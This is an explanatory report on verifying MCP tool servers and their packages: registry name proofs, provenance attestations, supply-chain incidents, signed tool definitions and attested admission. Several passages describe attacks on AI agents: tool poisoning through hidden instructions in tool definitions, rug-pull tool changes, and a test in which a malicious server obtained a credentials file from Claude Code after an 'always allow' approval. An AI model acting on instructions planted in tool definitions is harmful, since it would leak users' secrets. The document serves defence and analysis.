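GitHub login is the simplest way for authors to prove who they are. The publishing program prints a link and a short code. The author opens the link, logs in to GitHub and types the code. GitHub then confirms to the registry which account approved the request. If the account is `alice`, the registry lets the program publish any name that begins with `io.github.alice/`. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry never reads or changes the author's code, so the author does not need to give it access to any repository.

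GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running automated jobs, such as building and testing a new release. A job can request a signed statement from GitHub of which repository it is running in, and present this to the registry instead of a password. The author then doesn't have to store a long-lived registry password that could be stolen. For example, according to the Model Context Protocol registry's own description, a person who wants to publish under the name of the account `domdomegg` must either log in as `domdomegg` or run a job in one of that account's repositories.

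The other two proofs concern control of an internet domain. The registry writes domains backwards, so `example.com` becomes `com.example` and its subdomain `research.example.com` becomes `com.example.research`. One proof is a short text record in DNS, the domain name system, which is the public directory computers use to find the machine behind a domain name. Whoever manages a domain can add such a record, and the registry checks for it. The other proof is a file served from the domain. A DNS record counts for the domain and its subdomains, but a file counts only for the domain that serves it.

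This difference affects security because few people in most companies can edit DNS settings, but many more may be able to put a file on the website, including outside contractors and anyone who breaks into the web server. The registry fetches the file over an encrypted connection and does not follow redirects or fetch from private networks. A page on `example.com` that forwards visitors to another site therefore cannot be used to verify the domain. These precautions do not stop an attacker who can write to the folder that holds the file.

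### Publishing `com.example/mail`

Suppose the company behind `example.com` has written a mail server for agents and wants to list it as `com.example/mail`. The company chooses the DNS proof.

First, someone at the company generates a key pair, which consists of a private (secret) key and the matching public key. One command creates a file with both:

```
openssl genpkey -algorithm Ed25519 -out key.pem
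```

Ed25519 is a common method for digital signatures, and the registry's default. It also accepts a second method, ECDSA P-384.

Next, the company publishes the public key by adding a text record to `example.com`. The record gives the version of the format, the method and the key:

```
example.com.  TXT  "v=MCPv1; k=ed25519; p=<public key>"
```

The record has to be on the main domain. If the company puts it on a subdomain such as `_mcp-auth.example.com`, the login fails. The registry may not detect a new record for several minutes.

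The third step is the login:

```
mcp-publisher login dns --domain "example.com" --private-key "<private key>"
```

The program signs the current time with the private key, which never leaves the company, and sends the signature to the registry. The registry gets the public key from the record for `example.com` and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the sender must hold the matching private key. Only someone who manages the domain could have put the public key there, so the registry accepts the sender as speaking for `example.com`. Signing the time makes an old signature less useful to anyone who intercepts it.

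Finally, the registry returns a token, which the program saves. The example token in *Registry CLI Tool*, an unofficial guide from modelcontextprotocol.info, has an expiry date. The company writes `com.example/mail` as the name in its `server.json` file and runs `mcp-publisher publish`. The registry accepts the entry because the name begins with `com.example/`. With the same token, the company could publish `com.example/calendar` but not `com.example-mail/mail`, which belongs to the owner of a different domain.

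The file proof differs mainly in the second step. The company saves the same line of text in a file at `/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth` on its website, and logs in with `http` instead of `dns`.

Anyone who copies the private key can publish as `com.example` without changing the DNS settings. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a cloud service that signs on request without releasing the key. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives commands for using Google's and Microsoft's services.

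The registry tries every valid key it finds on the domain, so a former employee with a copy of last year's private key can still log in until someone deletes that key's record.

### Why only owners may publish under an organisation's name

On GitHub, an organisation is a shared account with its own repositories, ordinary members and a smaller group of owners who administer it. The registry once let any member publish under the organisation's name. It now checks the person's role on GitHub and lets only owners publish under that name.

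The old rule let any member of a GitHub organisation publish servers under the organisation's name. A large company's organisation may have thousands of members, including interns and contractors who work on a single repository. Any of them could have published a new server under the company's name, or a new version of one that customers already used, and so could an attacker who took over any one of their accounts.

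The change has made publishing less convenient. The interactive GitHub login currently does not work for organisations, even for their owners, because GitHub does not let that kind of login read a person's memberships. The registry receives an empty list and lets the user publish only under their personal name. To publish under the organisation's name, an owner has to use GitHub Actions or create a personal access token, which is a long password for programs. The token needs permission to read the organisation's membership. Without it, the owner is again limited to their personal name, and no warning appears.

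The token can also let people publish who were not meant to. Many teams store it in a repository so that an automated job can publish each release. By default, anyone who can change code in that repository can also change what the job does with the token, and the Model Context Protocol publishing guide warns that this lets all of them publish. Their access covers all of the organisation's servers, including those from other repositories.

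The guide recommends storing the token in a protected "environment", a GitHub feature that releases secrets only to certain jobs. The environment should accept only the main branch or release tags, and the main branch should accept only reviewed code. The strongest setting requires a named person to approve each release. An environment without these rules doesn't protect the token. GitHub automatically creates an empty environment if a job asks for one, so the settings file looks safe while the token is still open to everyone.

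Publishing through GitHub Actions identity avoids the stored token but may leave a similar gap. Permission to publish depends on the job running in one of the account's repositories, so someone who can edit the job might be able to publish without being an owner. The same protections for branches and releases are therefore sensible here too.

### What a proven name leaves open

A proven name shows that the publisher controlled a certain account or domain when they published the server, but not whether that account belongs to the company the user has in mind. The names `com.example/mail` and `io.github.example/mail` look like two products of one company, but the second belongs to whoever registered the username `example` on GitHub. Publishers choose the part after the slash, so `io.github.alice/example-mail` is equally valid. FakeGit's lookalike account would have passed a GitHub login.

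An entry can also have a title, which the publisher can choose freely. If a directory shows the title "Example Mail" and hides the full name, users don't see the part that the registry checked.

An early version of Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry FAQ* mentioned automatic blocking of names within a certain edit distance of existing ones (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another). The wording left it unclear whether this blocking already existed or was only planned, and the current FAQ no longer mentions it.

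Such a filter could catch `examp1e`, which is one change away from `example`. It would probably miss `example-official`, which is nine changes away. A limit loose enough to catch it would also block many legitimate short names. The terms of service forbid false claims of affiliation, but enforcement depends on someone noticing a violation.

Postmark's advice to start from the company's own documentation is more reliable. Someone who wants Example's mail server can look up its full name there and compare it character by character with the registry entry. A name under the company's own domain is easier to check because the reader can recognise the domain. With a GitHub name, the reader also has to confirm that the account belongs to the company.

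If the company lets `example.com` expire, a stranger can buy it, add a new key and publish the next version of `com.example/mail`. The login would succeed because it checks only the domain's current record. Publishers cannot withdraw their entries, so the company's earlier versions would stay in the registry and make the stranger's version look established. Public registration records usually show when the domain's current registration began, and a date later than the server's first version is a reason to check whether the domain has a new owner. But a sale between two owners may leave that date unchanged.

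Stolen credentials are the more immediate danger. The malware in the Oura clone collected the kind of credentials a thief needs to publish under a developer's name. A thief may not even need the password, because the GitHub login approves whichever program requested the code. A developer who enters a code sent by a stranger could be approving the stranger's copy of `mcp-publisher`. Developers can avoid this by entering only codes they have just requested.

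The proof also doesn't stop a malicious publisher who uses a real account, like the developer of `postmark-mcp`. OpenAI's identity check might have helped more, because the listing would have shown the developer's verified name where customers expected Postmark's, and there would have been a known person to pursue afterwards. The check probably deters some people, but an attacker with a stolen identity or a newly registered company may still pass it, and a verified publisher can turn dishonest after approval.

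## Checking that a package is what its publisher released

Someone who proves control of the name `com.example/mail` may not control the package listed under it, because publishing on npm or PyPI requires a separate account. If the registry checked only the name, a stranger could list Example's mail package under a name they control and later switch the entry to a different package.

### The server's name inside the package

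This is why the server's registry name has to appear inside the package. Every npm package contains a settings file called `package.json`, and Example's would need one extra line:

```json
{
  "name": "@example/mail",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "mcpName": "com.example/mail"
}
```

When Example publishes its registry entry, the registry compares `mcpName` with the name in the entry. Normally only someone who can publish `@example/mail` could have added that line, so a match shows that the package's owner agreed to the registry name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* sets out a different rule for each kind of package:

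| Package type | Where the name goes | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| npm | `mcpName` in `package.json` | The package's publisher agreed to the name |
| PyPI | A line with `mcp-name:` in the README | The name was in the README at release |
| NuGet (Microsoft's .NET platform) | The same line in the README | The name was in the README at release |
| Container image (a program packed with everything it needs to run) | A label on the image | Whoever built the image agreed to the name |
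| MCPB bundle (a local server in a single file) | Nowhere; the entry needs a hash of the file | The file is the one the entry's author hashed |

The README check is slightly weaker than the npm one. The line can sit in a hidden comment, so a contributor could slip their own registry name into a README change that the maintainers accept. After the next release, the contributor could list the genuine package under that name.

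MCPB bundles have no ownership check, although the registry rules that Glama (2026) reproduces require one for every package. The bundle's web address must contain the letters "mcp", which any attacker can arrange. The hash is more useful because hosts check it before installing, although the registry doesn't. A file swapped later on the download page will therefore fail to install.

The check on a container image can go out of date. The security company Zscaler puts its server's name in the README and on the image, as required, but its entry identifies the image by the tag `latest`, which Zscaler can move to a new image at any time. An entry can use the image's hash instead.

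None of these rules would have stopped `postmark-mcp`. Its developer owned the npm package and could have written a matching name into it. The registry also doesn't compare the package with the source code linked in the entry.

### Signing with a key and signing with a login

Traditionally, a publisher who signs packages creates one key pair, keeps the private key for years and signs the hash of every release with it. Users need to know which public key is the publisher's. A thief who copies the private key can sign malware until the publisher notices and users stop accepting the key.

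Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires this kind of signature on every file. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) looked for releases signed with a key that was new to the package. Thirty of them belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects publish lists of their signers' keys, and 29 of the new keys were on those lists. For another 27 releases from other projects, the signature did not show whether the signer was a new colleague or an impostor.

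Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The signer is usually an automated release job on GitHub Actions, and signing works like this:

1. The job gets a signed statement from GitHub of which repository and workflow it belongs to. (A workflow is the file of instructions for the job.)
2. It creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore with the statement.
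3. Sigstore returns a certificate that links the key to the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The job signs the package's hash, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that accepts new entries but no edits.
5. The job throws the private key away.

The certificate has expired by the time a user checks the signature, but the log entry shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this design greatly reduces the work of managing keys and makes signatures easier to audit.

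The log also helps investigators. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition. PyPI determined from the log and the attestations that the first of these had come through the project's own GitHub workflow rather than a stolen password or token (PyPI, 2024). This narrowed the search for the cause, but only after people had installed the malware.

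### What a provenance attestation records

A signature on a hash identifies the signer but not how the package came about. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for secure builds, defines a longer signed statement called a provenance attestation. It records the system that built the package, the source code, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of other software that went into the build. For Example's mail server, a simplified attestation might contain:

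```json
{
  "package": "@example/mail@2.3.0",
  "hash": "9f2c...",
  "builder": "GitHub-hosted runner",
  "repository": "example/mail",
  "workflow": "release.yml",
  "ref": "refs/tags/v2.3.0",
  "commit": "41be..."
}
```

`commit` identifies one exact state of the source code, so a reviewer can read the code that supposedly went into the package. But Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found projects whose release job edits the source code and saves the edits as a new commit before building. The attestation then contains the commit that started the job, which lacks those edits.

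npm and PyPI both accept attestations with Sigstore signatures, but neither requires them.

### Verifying a package step by step

Someone who wants to check version 2.3.0 of `@example/mail` would do the following:

1. Download the package without installing it, and compute its hash. Some packages run code during installation, so installing first would defeat the purpose.
2. Compare the hash with the one in the attestation. A mismatch means that the attestation belongs to a different file, perhaps because somebody altered the package after the build.
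3. Check the signature, the certificate and the log entry. An invalid signature means that someone changed the attestation or signed it with another key. If the log entry is missing, there is no good evidence that the signer used the certificate before it expired.
4. Compare the builder, repository and workflow with the ones you expect. A problem here may not produce an error message. The attestation is perfectly valid, but it contains `examp1e/mail` where it should have `example/mail`.

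Without step 4, the other steps give little protection against an attacker, because anyone can open a free GitHub account, build malware there and get a genuine attestation for it, with a matching hash and a valid signature.

Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro replayed this rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and it caught 17. But pnpm checks only whether a package has provenance, and ignores which repository the provenance comes from. With the access they already had, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence. For 13 of those, provenance from a repository of their own would have been enough.

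The expected repository has to come from a source other than the package. The publisher fills in the `repository` field in the registry entry, so an impostor can make it match the attestation. The company's own documentation is a better source, as it is for the server's name. GitHub's `gh attestation verify` command can then compare the signer with the identity the user supplies.

A check can also compare too much of the signer's identity. Santos-Grueiro checked whether the full identity stayed the same from release to release, and it changed in 125 of 165 packages, largely because the certificate includes the branch or tag and many projects create a new tag for each version. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the number to 23. A sensible rule is to require the right repository and workflow file but accept any release tag. If a project uses a workflow from another repository, the signer's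 identity contains that other repository, and a separate field in the certificate contains the source repository.

### When there is no attestation

Most packages have no attestation, so a missing attestation is weak evidence of an attack unless the package's earlier versions had one. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a widely used library for web requests. Unlike earlier versions, these did not come from the build job that the project had registered with npm as its trusted publisher, so pnpm's rule would have flagged both.

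The rule would not have helped with litellm and telnyx, two Python packages that attackers compromised that same month. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious releases followed the exposure of an API token. Neither package's earlier releases had attestations, so a release without one looked normal.

Honest maintainers sometimes publish by hand. In 2023 the maintainers of semver, a small library downloaded about a billion times a week, fixed a security flaw in an older version and published the fix without a provenance attestation. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, pnpm refused to install 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and that fix caused 14 of the refusals. A missing attestation is a good reason to ask the publisher what happened, but rejecting every release without one would block some security fixes.

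### When the project's own pipeline releases malware

On 24 April 2026, someone with a two-day-old GitHub account attacked elementary-data, a Python tool for monitoring data quality, by posting a comment on an open change request. One of the project's automated jobs ran part of the comment as a command, which gave the attacker the job's access to the repository. The attacker then created a commit outside every branch, with an added file that steals passwords and keys whenever Python starts, and used the project's normal release job to build that commit. The malicious version reached PyPI about ten minutes after the comment.

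Trend Micro's *Analyzing TeamPCP’s Supply Chain Attacks* puts the tool at more than 1.1 million downloads a month. heise online's *Script Injection and Data Theft* reports that the developers removed the release a little over 11 hours later. The same job also published a container image and moved the `latest` tag to it, so anyone who installed the image by that tag got the malware without choosing a new version.

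Accounts differ on whether the malicious elementary-data package was signed. Trend Micro writes that the project's own pipeline signed it and that it passed every standard check on PyPI. But Sharma (2026), in *elementary-data Compromised on PyPI and GHCR*, shows that the job uploaded the package with a stored username and password. The only signature Sharma describes is GitHub's "Verified" badge on the forged commit, which is not an attestation for the package. The incident clearly shows that a release pipeline can publish malware, but it is doubtful evidence that the malware had valid provenance.

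An attestation might not have exposed the attack anyway, because it would have listed the correct repository and workflow. It might even have listed a harmless commit, since the release job fetched the code for whatever tag the attacker requested, which could differ from the code the job started from.

A clearer case came on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that publishing them took six minutes. All 84 had valid attestations with the correct repository, workflow, branch and builder, so they would have passed all four steps.

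SLSA (2026) explains how the attackers did this. They proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the repository, and a badly configured job ran their code as if it were the project's own. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded files that several jobs share. The release job later loaded the cache and ran the attackers' code, which read the job's login token from memory and used it to sign and publish packages. The worm then spread to other publishers, and the number of affected packages passed 170.

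SLSA grades build systems by level. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so one build cannot plant files for another or access the signing secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the security company StepSecurity as describing the TanStack attestations as Level 3, but according to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

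SLSA argues that a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is sound with regard to the cache. Level 3 would not have fixed the badly configured job, which could have leaked other secrets. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by using a shared workflow that someone else controls, so users have to trust whoever controls it.

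The one visible sign of trouble was that both release jobs that published malware to npm ended with the status "failure", because the project's own tests had found a problem. Standard verification tools ignore the job's status. An alert for packages that come from failed jobs could have caught the attack within minutes.

Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware from April 2023 to September 2026 includes 4,229 malicious versions. Attackers published 119 of them, across 46 packages, through the projects' own trusted publishers. This route is still uncommon, and TanStack probably accounts for most of the 119. Neither TanStack's libraries nor elementary-data is a tool server, but tool server developers publish on the same registries and can make the same mistakes in their release jobs.

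Waiting briefly before installing a new release can protect users from attacks that signatures don't catch. Anyone who had waited a day would have avoided the malicious version of elementary-data. The delay works because other people install the release first and report any problems, so it is less useful for an obscure server that hardly anyone examines.

### Dishonest publishers

A dishonest publisher can obtain a valid attestation for a harmful package without breaking into anything. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have done so by putting the harmful line in a public repository and building the package there, as could the attackers behind the fake Lighter and Aster servers. The attestation would have led a reviewer to the right code, but the reviewer would still have had to recognise that it was dangerous.

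### Rebuilding the package from its source

An independent party can also rebuild the package from the public source code and compare the result with the published file. This can expose malware that entered during the build. A clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have contained the attackers' code, because that code came from the poisoned cache.

Solarin and colleagues tried to automatically rebuild 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI and the main Rust and Ruby registries. They counted a rebuild as a match even if it differed from the published package in timestamps or in files that don't affect what the program does. Among npm packages without attestations, their software rebuilt 50.9%, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched, for an overall match rate of about 27%. The equivalent rate for PyPI is about 32%. Both rates somewhat overstate how many packages can be matched, because the researchers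 left out packages with no link to a public repository.

Packages with attestations did much better, at about 53% overall on npm. Most of that advantage came from the projects, which tend to have tidier builds. Rebuilding the same npm packages with and without the attestation information showed a difference of only 1.5 percentage points.

Most of the mismatches investigated had ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool, so a mismatch is very weak evidence of tampering until someone has looked into it. A match is still good evidence that nobody tampered with the build.

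### A proposal for registries to sign as well

Suppose Example keeps `@example/mail` on a private registry for its staff. An attacker who learns the name may be able to publish a package with the same name and a higher version number on a public registry, and a badly configured installer will fetch the attacker's package. This is called dependency confusion. Sigstore doesn't help here, because its log records who signed a package but not which registry supplied it.

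*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes requiring two signatures. The publisher signs the package first. The registry then checks that signature, recomputes the hash, confirms that the publisher may use the namespace, and adds its own signature. Users record which registry may supply packages in a namespace such as `@example`, along with the fingerprint of that registry's key, and their installer rejects any package in that namespace that doesn't match both.

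McCann compares eight existing systems and finds that none combines mandatory publisher signatures, a registry with its own key, mandatory registry signatures and enforcement by the installer. The table below follows that comparison except for two entries. McCann lists no registry signature for npm, but Santos-Grueiro reports that npm signs every release with its own key. McCann also describes Maven's publisher signatures as optional, while Santos-Grueiro reports that Maven Central requires them.

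| System | Publisher's signature | Registry's signature |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Optional, through Sigstore | On every release |
| PyPI | Optional, through Sigstore | None |
| Cargo (Rust) | None built in | None |
| Go modules | None; a public log of hashes instead | None |
| Hex.pm (Erlang and Elixir) | None separate from the registry's | Covers the package and the registry's name |
| Container images | Optional | None |
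| NuGet | Optional | Optional, and not checked by default |
| Maven Central (Java) | Required | None |

The corrections make the existing systems look a little better but don't overturn McCann's conclusion. McCann's company builds the proposed system, and the paper's proof that dependency confusion would become impossible assumes that nobody can steal a signing key. The design also brings back long-lived keys for publishers, which Sigstore was meant to make unnecessary.

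For tool servers, the proposal would mainly help companies that run private package registries. It would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, whose developer published under a permitted name. McCann leaves lookalike names out of scope, and the proposal offers little protection when a project's own release job builds and signs the malware.

### How many packages have attestations

Nobody appears to have published a count of MCP packages with attestations, or of hosts that check them. The closest figures cover package registries as a whole. Solarin and colleagues found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had attestations or similar records for their latest version. Santos-Grueiro found provenance for 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. Since the typical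 tool server is new and obscure, the share among MCP packages is probably closer to the lower figures.

Few users seem to enforce any rule about provenance. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched on pnpm's check, and 37.1% of them made exceptions for particular packages. *MCPGuard* (2025) noted that MCP implementations did not require any check on where an update came from.

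Whoever approves a local server should assume that the host will not verify its provenance. Many hosts start servers with commands such as `npx` or `uvx`, which can download and run a package in one step, so the approver should verify the package before adding the server to the host's settings.

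## Checking a server that runs on someone else's machine

Someone approving a remote server has only a web address and a list of tools, with no package to download, hash or rebuild. An attestation for published source code doesn't solve this, because the operator may be running different code.

### The name and the address

The official registry does not check a server's address, even if the publisher has proved control of a domain. According to Model Context Protocol, the owner of `example.com` can list `com.example/mail` with an address on a different domain.

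Until November 2025, the registry required a server's address to match its namespace. *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* (joelverhagen, 2025) replaced that rule with a requirement for an encrypted connection, which every remote server on the registry already used. The old rule was presumably awkward for publishers who rent space on a hosting company's domain, but it tied a server's name to its address, and users now have to check that link themselves.

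If `com.example/mail` points to `mcp.example.com`, the same company normally controls both. If it points elsewhere, the company's own documentation should confirm the address.

A stranger can also list Example's real address under their own name. Calls made through that entry go to the real server, so the entry appears to work. But the stranger writes the entry's description and connection settings, and can change the address in a later version. The registry's documentation therefore warns directories not to treat a shared address as a sign of endorsement.

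### What OX Security found behind the addresses

OX Security, a company that sells security products, studied 15,465 publicly listed servers in 2026. After removing duplicates, its researchers had 5,095 hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies a machine or service) and looked up where each one led. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads the research team, gives the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026):

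| Finding | Share of hostnames | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted outside the United States | 15.6% | 795 |
| No longer leads anywhere | 2.3% | 117 |
| Runs through a consumer tunnel | 0.45% | 23 |
| On an expired domain that anyone can buy | 0.1% | 6 |

The six expired domains are the most serious finding. Anyone can register one for $4 to $12 a year. Any host that still has the old address in its settings would then send its calls to the new owner, who would not have to publish anything in a registry.

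A consumer tunnel gives a program on a home computer a public web address. OX infers that the 23 or so servers using one run on personal machines, probably on home networks. A personal machine may be fine for a hobby project, but it is a poor place to send a company's documents. The hosting country matters to companies with rules about where their data may go, but it is weak evidence of the operator's honesty. An operator could also start on an American machine and later route the traffic abroad.

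Siman Tov Bustan writes that the sample came from five registries, while Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, lists only three: the official registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of Cline, a coding agent. OX's claim that it found "no review" is too strong if the sample included GitHub's hand-picked registry. OX benefits from making these servers look dangerous, but this is more likely to have affected its conclusions than its counts, which other researchers could repeat.

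OX also tested how much access a single approval can grant. In Claude Code running the old model Haiku 3.5, a malicious server requested a harmless file and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a type of file that often holds passwords, and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow".

### The certificate and the operator

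When a host connects to a remote server over an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate that an outside authority has issued for its domain. The certificate shows that the host has reached the domain in the address and not an impostor along the way, but not that the domain's owner is honest. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) points out that an attacker can get a valid certificate for a domain the attacker owns. Anyone who buys one of OX's six expired domains could also get a valid certificate for it.

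The operator's legal identity is more useful, because it gives the customer somebody to sign a contract with and hold responsible. OpenAI verifies this identity for its directory, but the official registry does not. Trusted Shops' *MCP Discovery for Trust Verification* describes a tool that an agent could call before connecting to an unfamiliar service. The tool would take a web address and return verified details of the owner's identity, the owner's reputation and what a customer can do if something goes wrong. It also runs on an MCP server, so the user would have to trust that server first.

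### Signed tool definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed that providers sign their tool definitions. ETDI stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, and it works like this:

1. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it.
2. The host checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. If the signature is missing or invalid, the host can hide the tool, show a warning or block it.
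3. The user approves the tool. The host stores the version number, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
4. When the host next receives the definition, it compares it with the stored record. A new version needs fresh approval. So does a definition that has changed under the same version number, which the host also logs as tampering.

For step 2, the host needs the provider's public key. The key could come with the host or from a trusted list, but keeping track of thousands of authors' keys would be hard. Bhatt and colleagues therefore also describe a version that uses OAuth, a common standard for issuing access tokens. An identity provider, a service that vouches for accounts, issues the tool a signed token valid only for one version and its approved scopes. The host then has to trust a few identity providers instead of every author, and an identity provider can cancel a stolen token.

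The ETDI proposal would stop a stranger from copying another company's tool definition and passing it off as genuine. Bhatt and colleagues call this "tool poisoning", but the term usually means hiding instructions in a tool definition, which ETDI would not stop because a provider can sign a definition that contains them.

Its protection against rug pulls is also weaker than the paper suggests. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that keeps the version number 1.0 while its new code searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads them. The signature covers the tool's definition but not its code, so the host would detect no change.

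To narrow this gap, the definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests the tool's backend accepts and the replies it gives. A change to the contract would then force a new version. However, an operator can make a tool steal data without changing the format of its requests or replies. The operator also writes the contract and computes the hash, so this check relies on the operator's honesty.

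Bhatt and colleagues released a prototype but did not measure how many attacks it stops or how much it slows calls. They acknowledge that it adds delay, that somebody has to manage the keys, and that both providers and hosts would need to adopt it. They also leave open how to ask users for repeated approvals without making the product unpleasant to use.

### Attested admission

Metere's design instead starts by checking whether somebody the host trusts has vouched for the server. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes agent software and includes the design in its products. It wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool they might offer, such as one that deletes all of a user's messages.

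Under this design, the server publishes a signed statement at a fixed address on its own domain. For Example's mail server, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "com.example.mail",
  "publisher": "example",
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "clearance": "internal",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["mcp.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-2026",
  "signature": "<signature over the other fields>"
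}
```

`clearance` is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. The default scale has six levels, beginning with "public" and "internal", but a hospital or a bank can use its own. `netAllowedHosts` lists the machines from which the statement is valid.

The host has a trust root, which is a list of the signing keys it accepts and the levels that each key may vouch for. In the strict version of Enclawed's software, the host locks this list as it starts up, so an attacker who manipulates the model cannot add a key. The host fetches the statement and checks the following, in order:

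1. The statement is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and identifies the signing key.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows this key to vouch for the stated level.
6. The signature matches the contents.
7. The level is high enough for the data involved.
8. If the statement lists machines, the server's address is one of them.

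The strict version refuses the server at the first failure. The open version only records a warning and leaves the decision to the host.

Even after a server passes, the model can use only the tools on a list that the host's operator writes for that server. The host refuses calls to any other tool before it sends anything over the network. If the list for a mail server includes searching and drafting but not deleting, a manipulated model cannot delete the user's mail through that server, even if the server advertises a deletion tool. The host records its decisions in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

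### How well attested admission works

All 48 of Metere's automated tests passed against simulated servers. The tests included 31 disguised tool names and 12 invalid statements, all of which the software refused. Metere then used a small language model, llama3.2, to generate attacks consisting of 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged statements. The software accepted none of them.

These totals are less impressive than they look. The software accepts only tool names that match the list exactly, so it would refuse any number of near misses. The model also had no signing key, so it could have produced a valid signature only by an extremely unlikely guess. Metere's tests were more informative when they exposed a flaw in an earlier version of the software, which did not tie a statement to the server's address. Check 8 now fixes this flaw, but the list of machines is optional, and a statement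 without one could still be copied to another server.

Metere also ran the software against Google's live Gmail server. The software forwarded a call to a permitted tool and blocked a call to a forbidden one. Because Google does not publish an admission statement, the host skipped the eight checks and relied on a signed extension from Enclawed that contains the server's address and permitted tools. In the case that inspired the design, most of the protection therefore came from the list of permitted tools. A host could adopt such a list today without waiting for servers to publish anything.

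The signed statement contains no hash of the server's code or tool definitions, and its version number is only a claim. The list of permitted tools identifies them only by name, so a tool called `search_threads` could get a new description or new code and remain on the list. Metere accepts that an admitted server may change or misbehave within its permitted tools, and leaves those problems to other software. The statement has no expiry date of its own, and the design has no online way to withdraw it if somebody steals the signing key.

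Somebody also has to choose the keys in the trust root. A company that uses a dozen servers from suppliers it knows can manage this. A trust root would not help someone who has just found an unfamiliar server in a directory, because the host has no reason to trust the key that signed the server's statement.

### What the MCP project has adopted

Metere has proposed the design as an addition to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In June 2026, the *Security Charter*, which sets out the work of MCP's security group, listed the proposal as a draft. The group's agenda also included the integrity of server packages and changes to a server after approval, but nobody was leading either item. By late November, MCP had no accepted or final proposal for signing servers or their tool definitions.

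The project has adopted Server Cards, which are small public files that describe a remote server. According to Lumar's *MCP server card*, the proposal became final on 6 October 2026 and the format has been in beta since 27 October. Nobody has published a count of servers with cards. Support is optional, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* says developers have to switch on extensions of this kind themselves.

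A Server Card helps a host find and connect to a server, but it is weak evidence of who runs the server. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, an early version from June, describes a card with the server's name, version, description and addresses. The card leaves out the tools, which the host still has to request from the server. The operator normally publishes the card on the same domain as the server, so an attacker who takes over the domain can replace both.

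In *MCP DNS Discovery*, Morrison (2026) proposes putting a server's public key in the domain's DNS records so that hosts can pin it. A host that pinned the key could notice if a new owner of the domain used a different one, but it would also have to handle legitimate key changes. The proposal is an individual draft, and the April version expired on 9 October.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025 to let agents from different developers work together, already has a format for signatures. Each agent has an Agent Card, which contains its address and a description of its skills, and providers have been able to sign the card since version 0.3. If a host knows which key to expect, it can use the signature to check a card that it got from a directory instead of the provider's own domain. But signing is optional, and the signature covers only what the provider claims about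 the agent. As with a signed tool definition, an operator can change the agent's code without changing the card.

### Proof from the hardware

Some processors can provide evidence of which program is running. They have a sealed area that is designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. In outline, hardware attestation works as follows:

1. The operator loads the server's program into the sealed area.
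2. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that is tied to the chip.
3. The server sends the signed hash to the host while they set up the encrypted connection.
4. The host checks the signature and compares the hash with one from a public build of the source code.

CoBrowser's *Remotely Attestable MCP Server* is a working example. Its certificate contains values that identify the running code, and anyone can build the published code and check that it produces the same values. Archestra's rating page for the project, *attestable-mcp-server*, gives it 4 out of 40 points for how much of MCP it implements, so it is closer to a demonstration than a product. The host also has to know how to check the proof, because an ordinary host that ignores it is no safer than before.

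Hardware attestation could reveal a silent change to the code, which the signed definitions and statements above cannot. If the operator altered the program and restarted it, the hash would change, and a host that had pinned the old hash could refuse to connect.

But a matching hash is only as useful as the review of the source code behind it. The approver needs source code that builds into the same program every time, and Solarin and colleagues' low success rate with ordinary packages suggests that few projects can provide it. If the source is secret, outsiders cannot link the hash to code they have read, although an auditor with access could do so for them.

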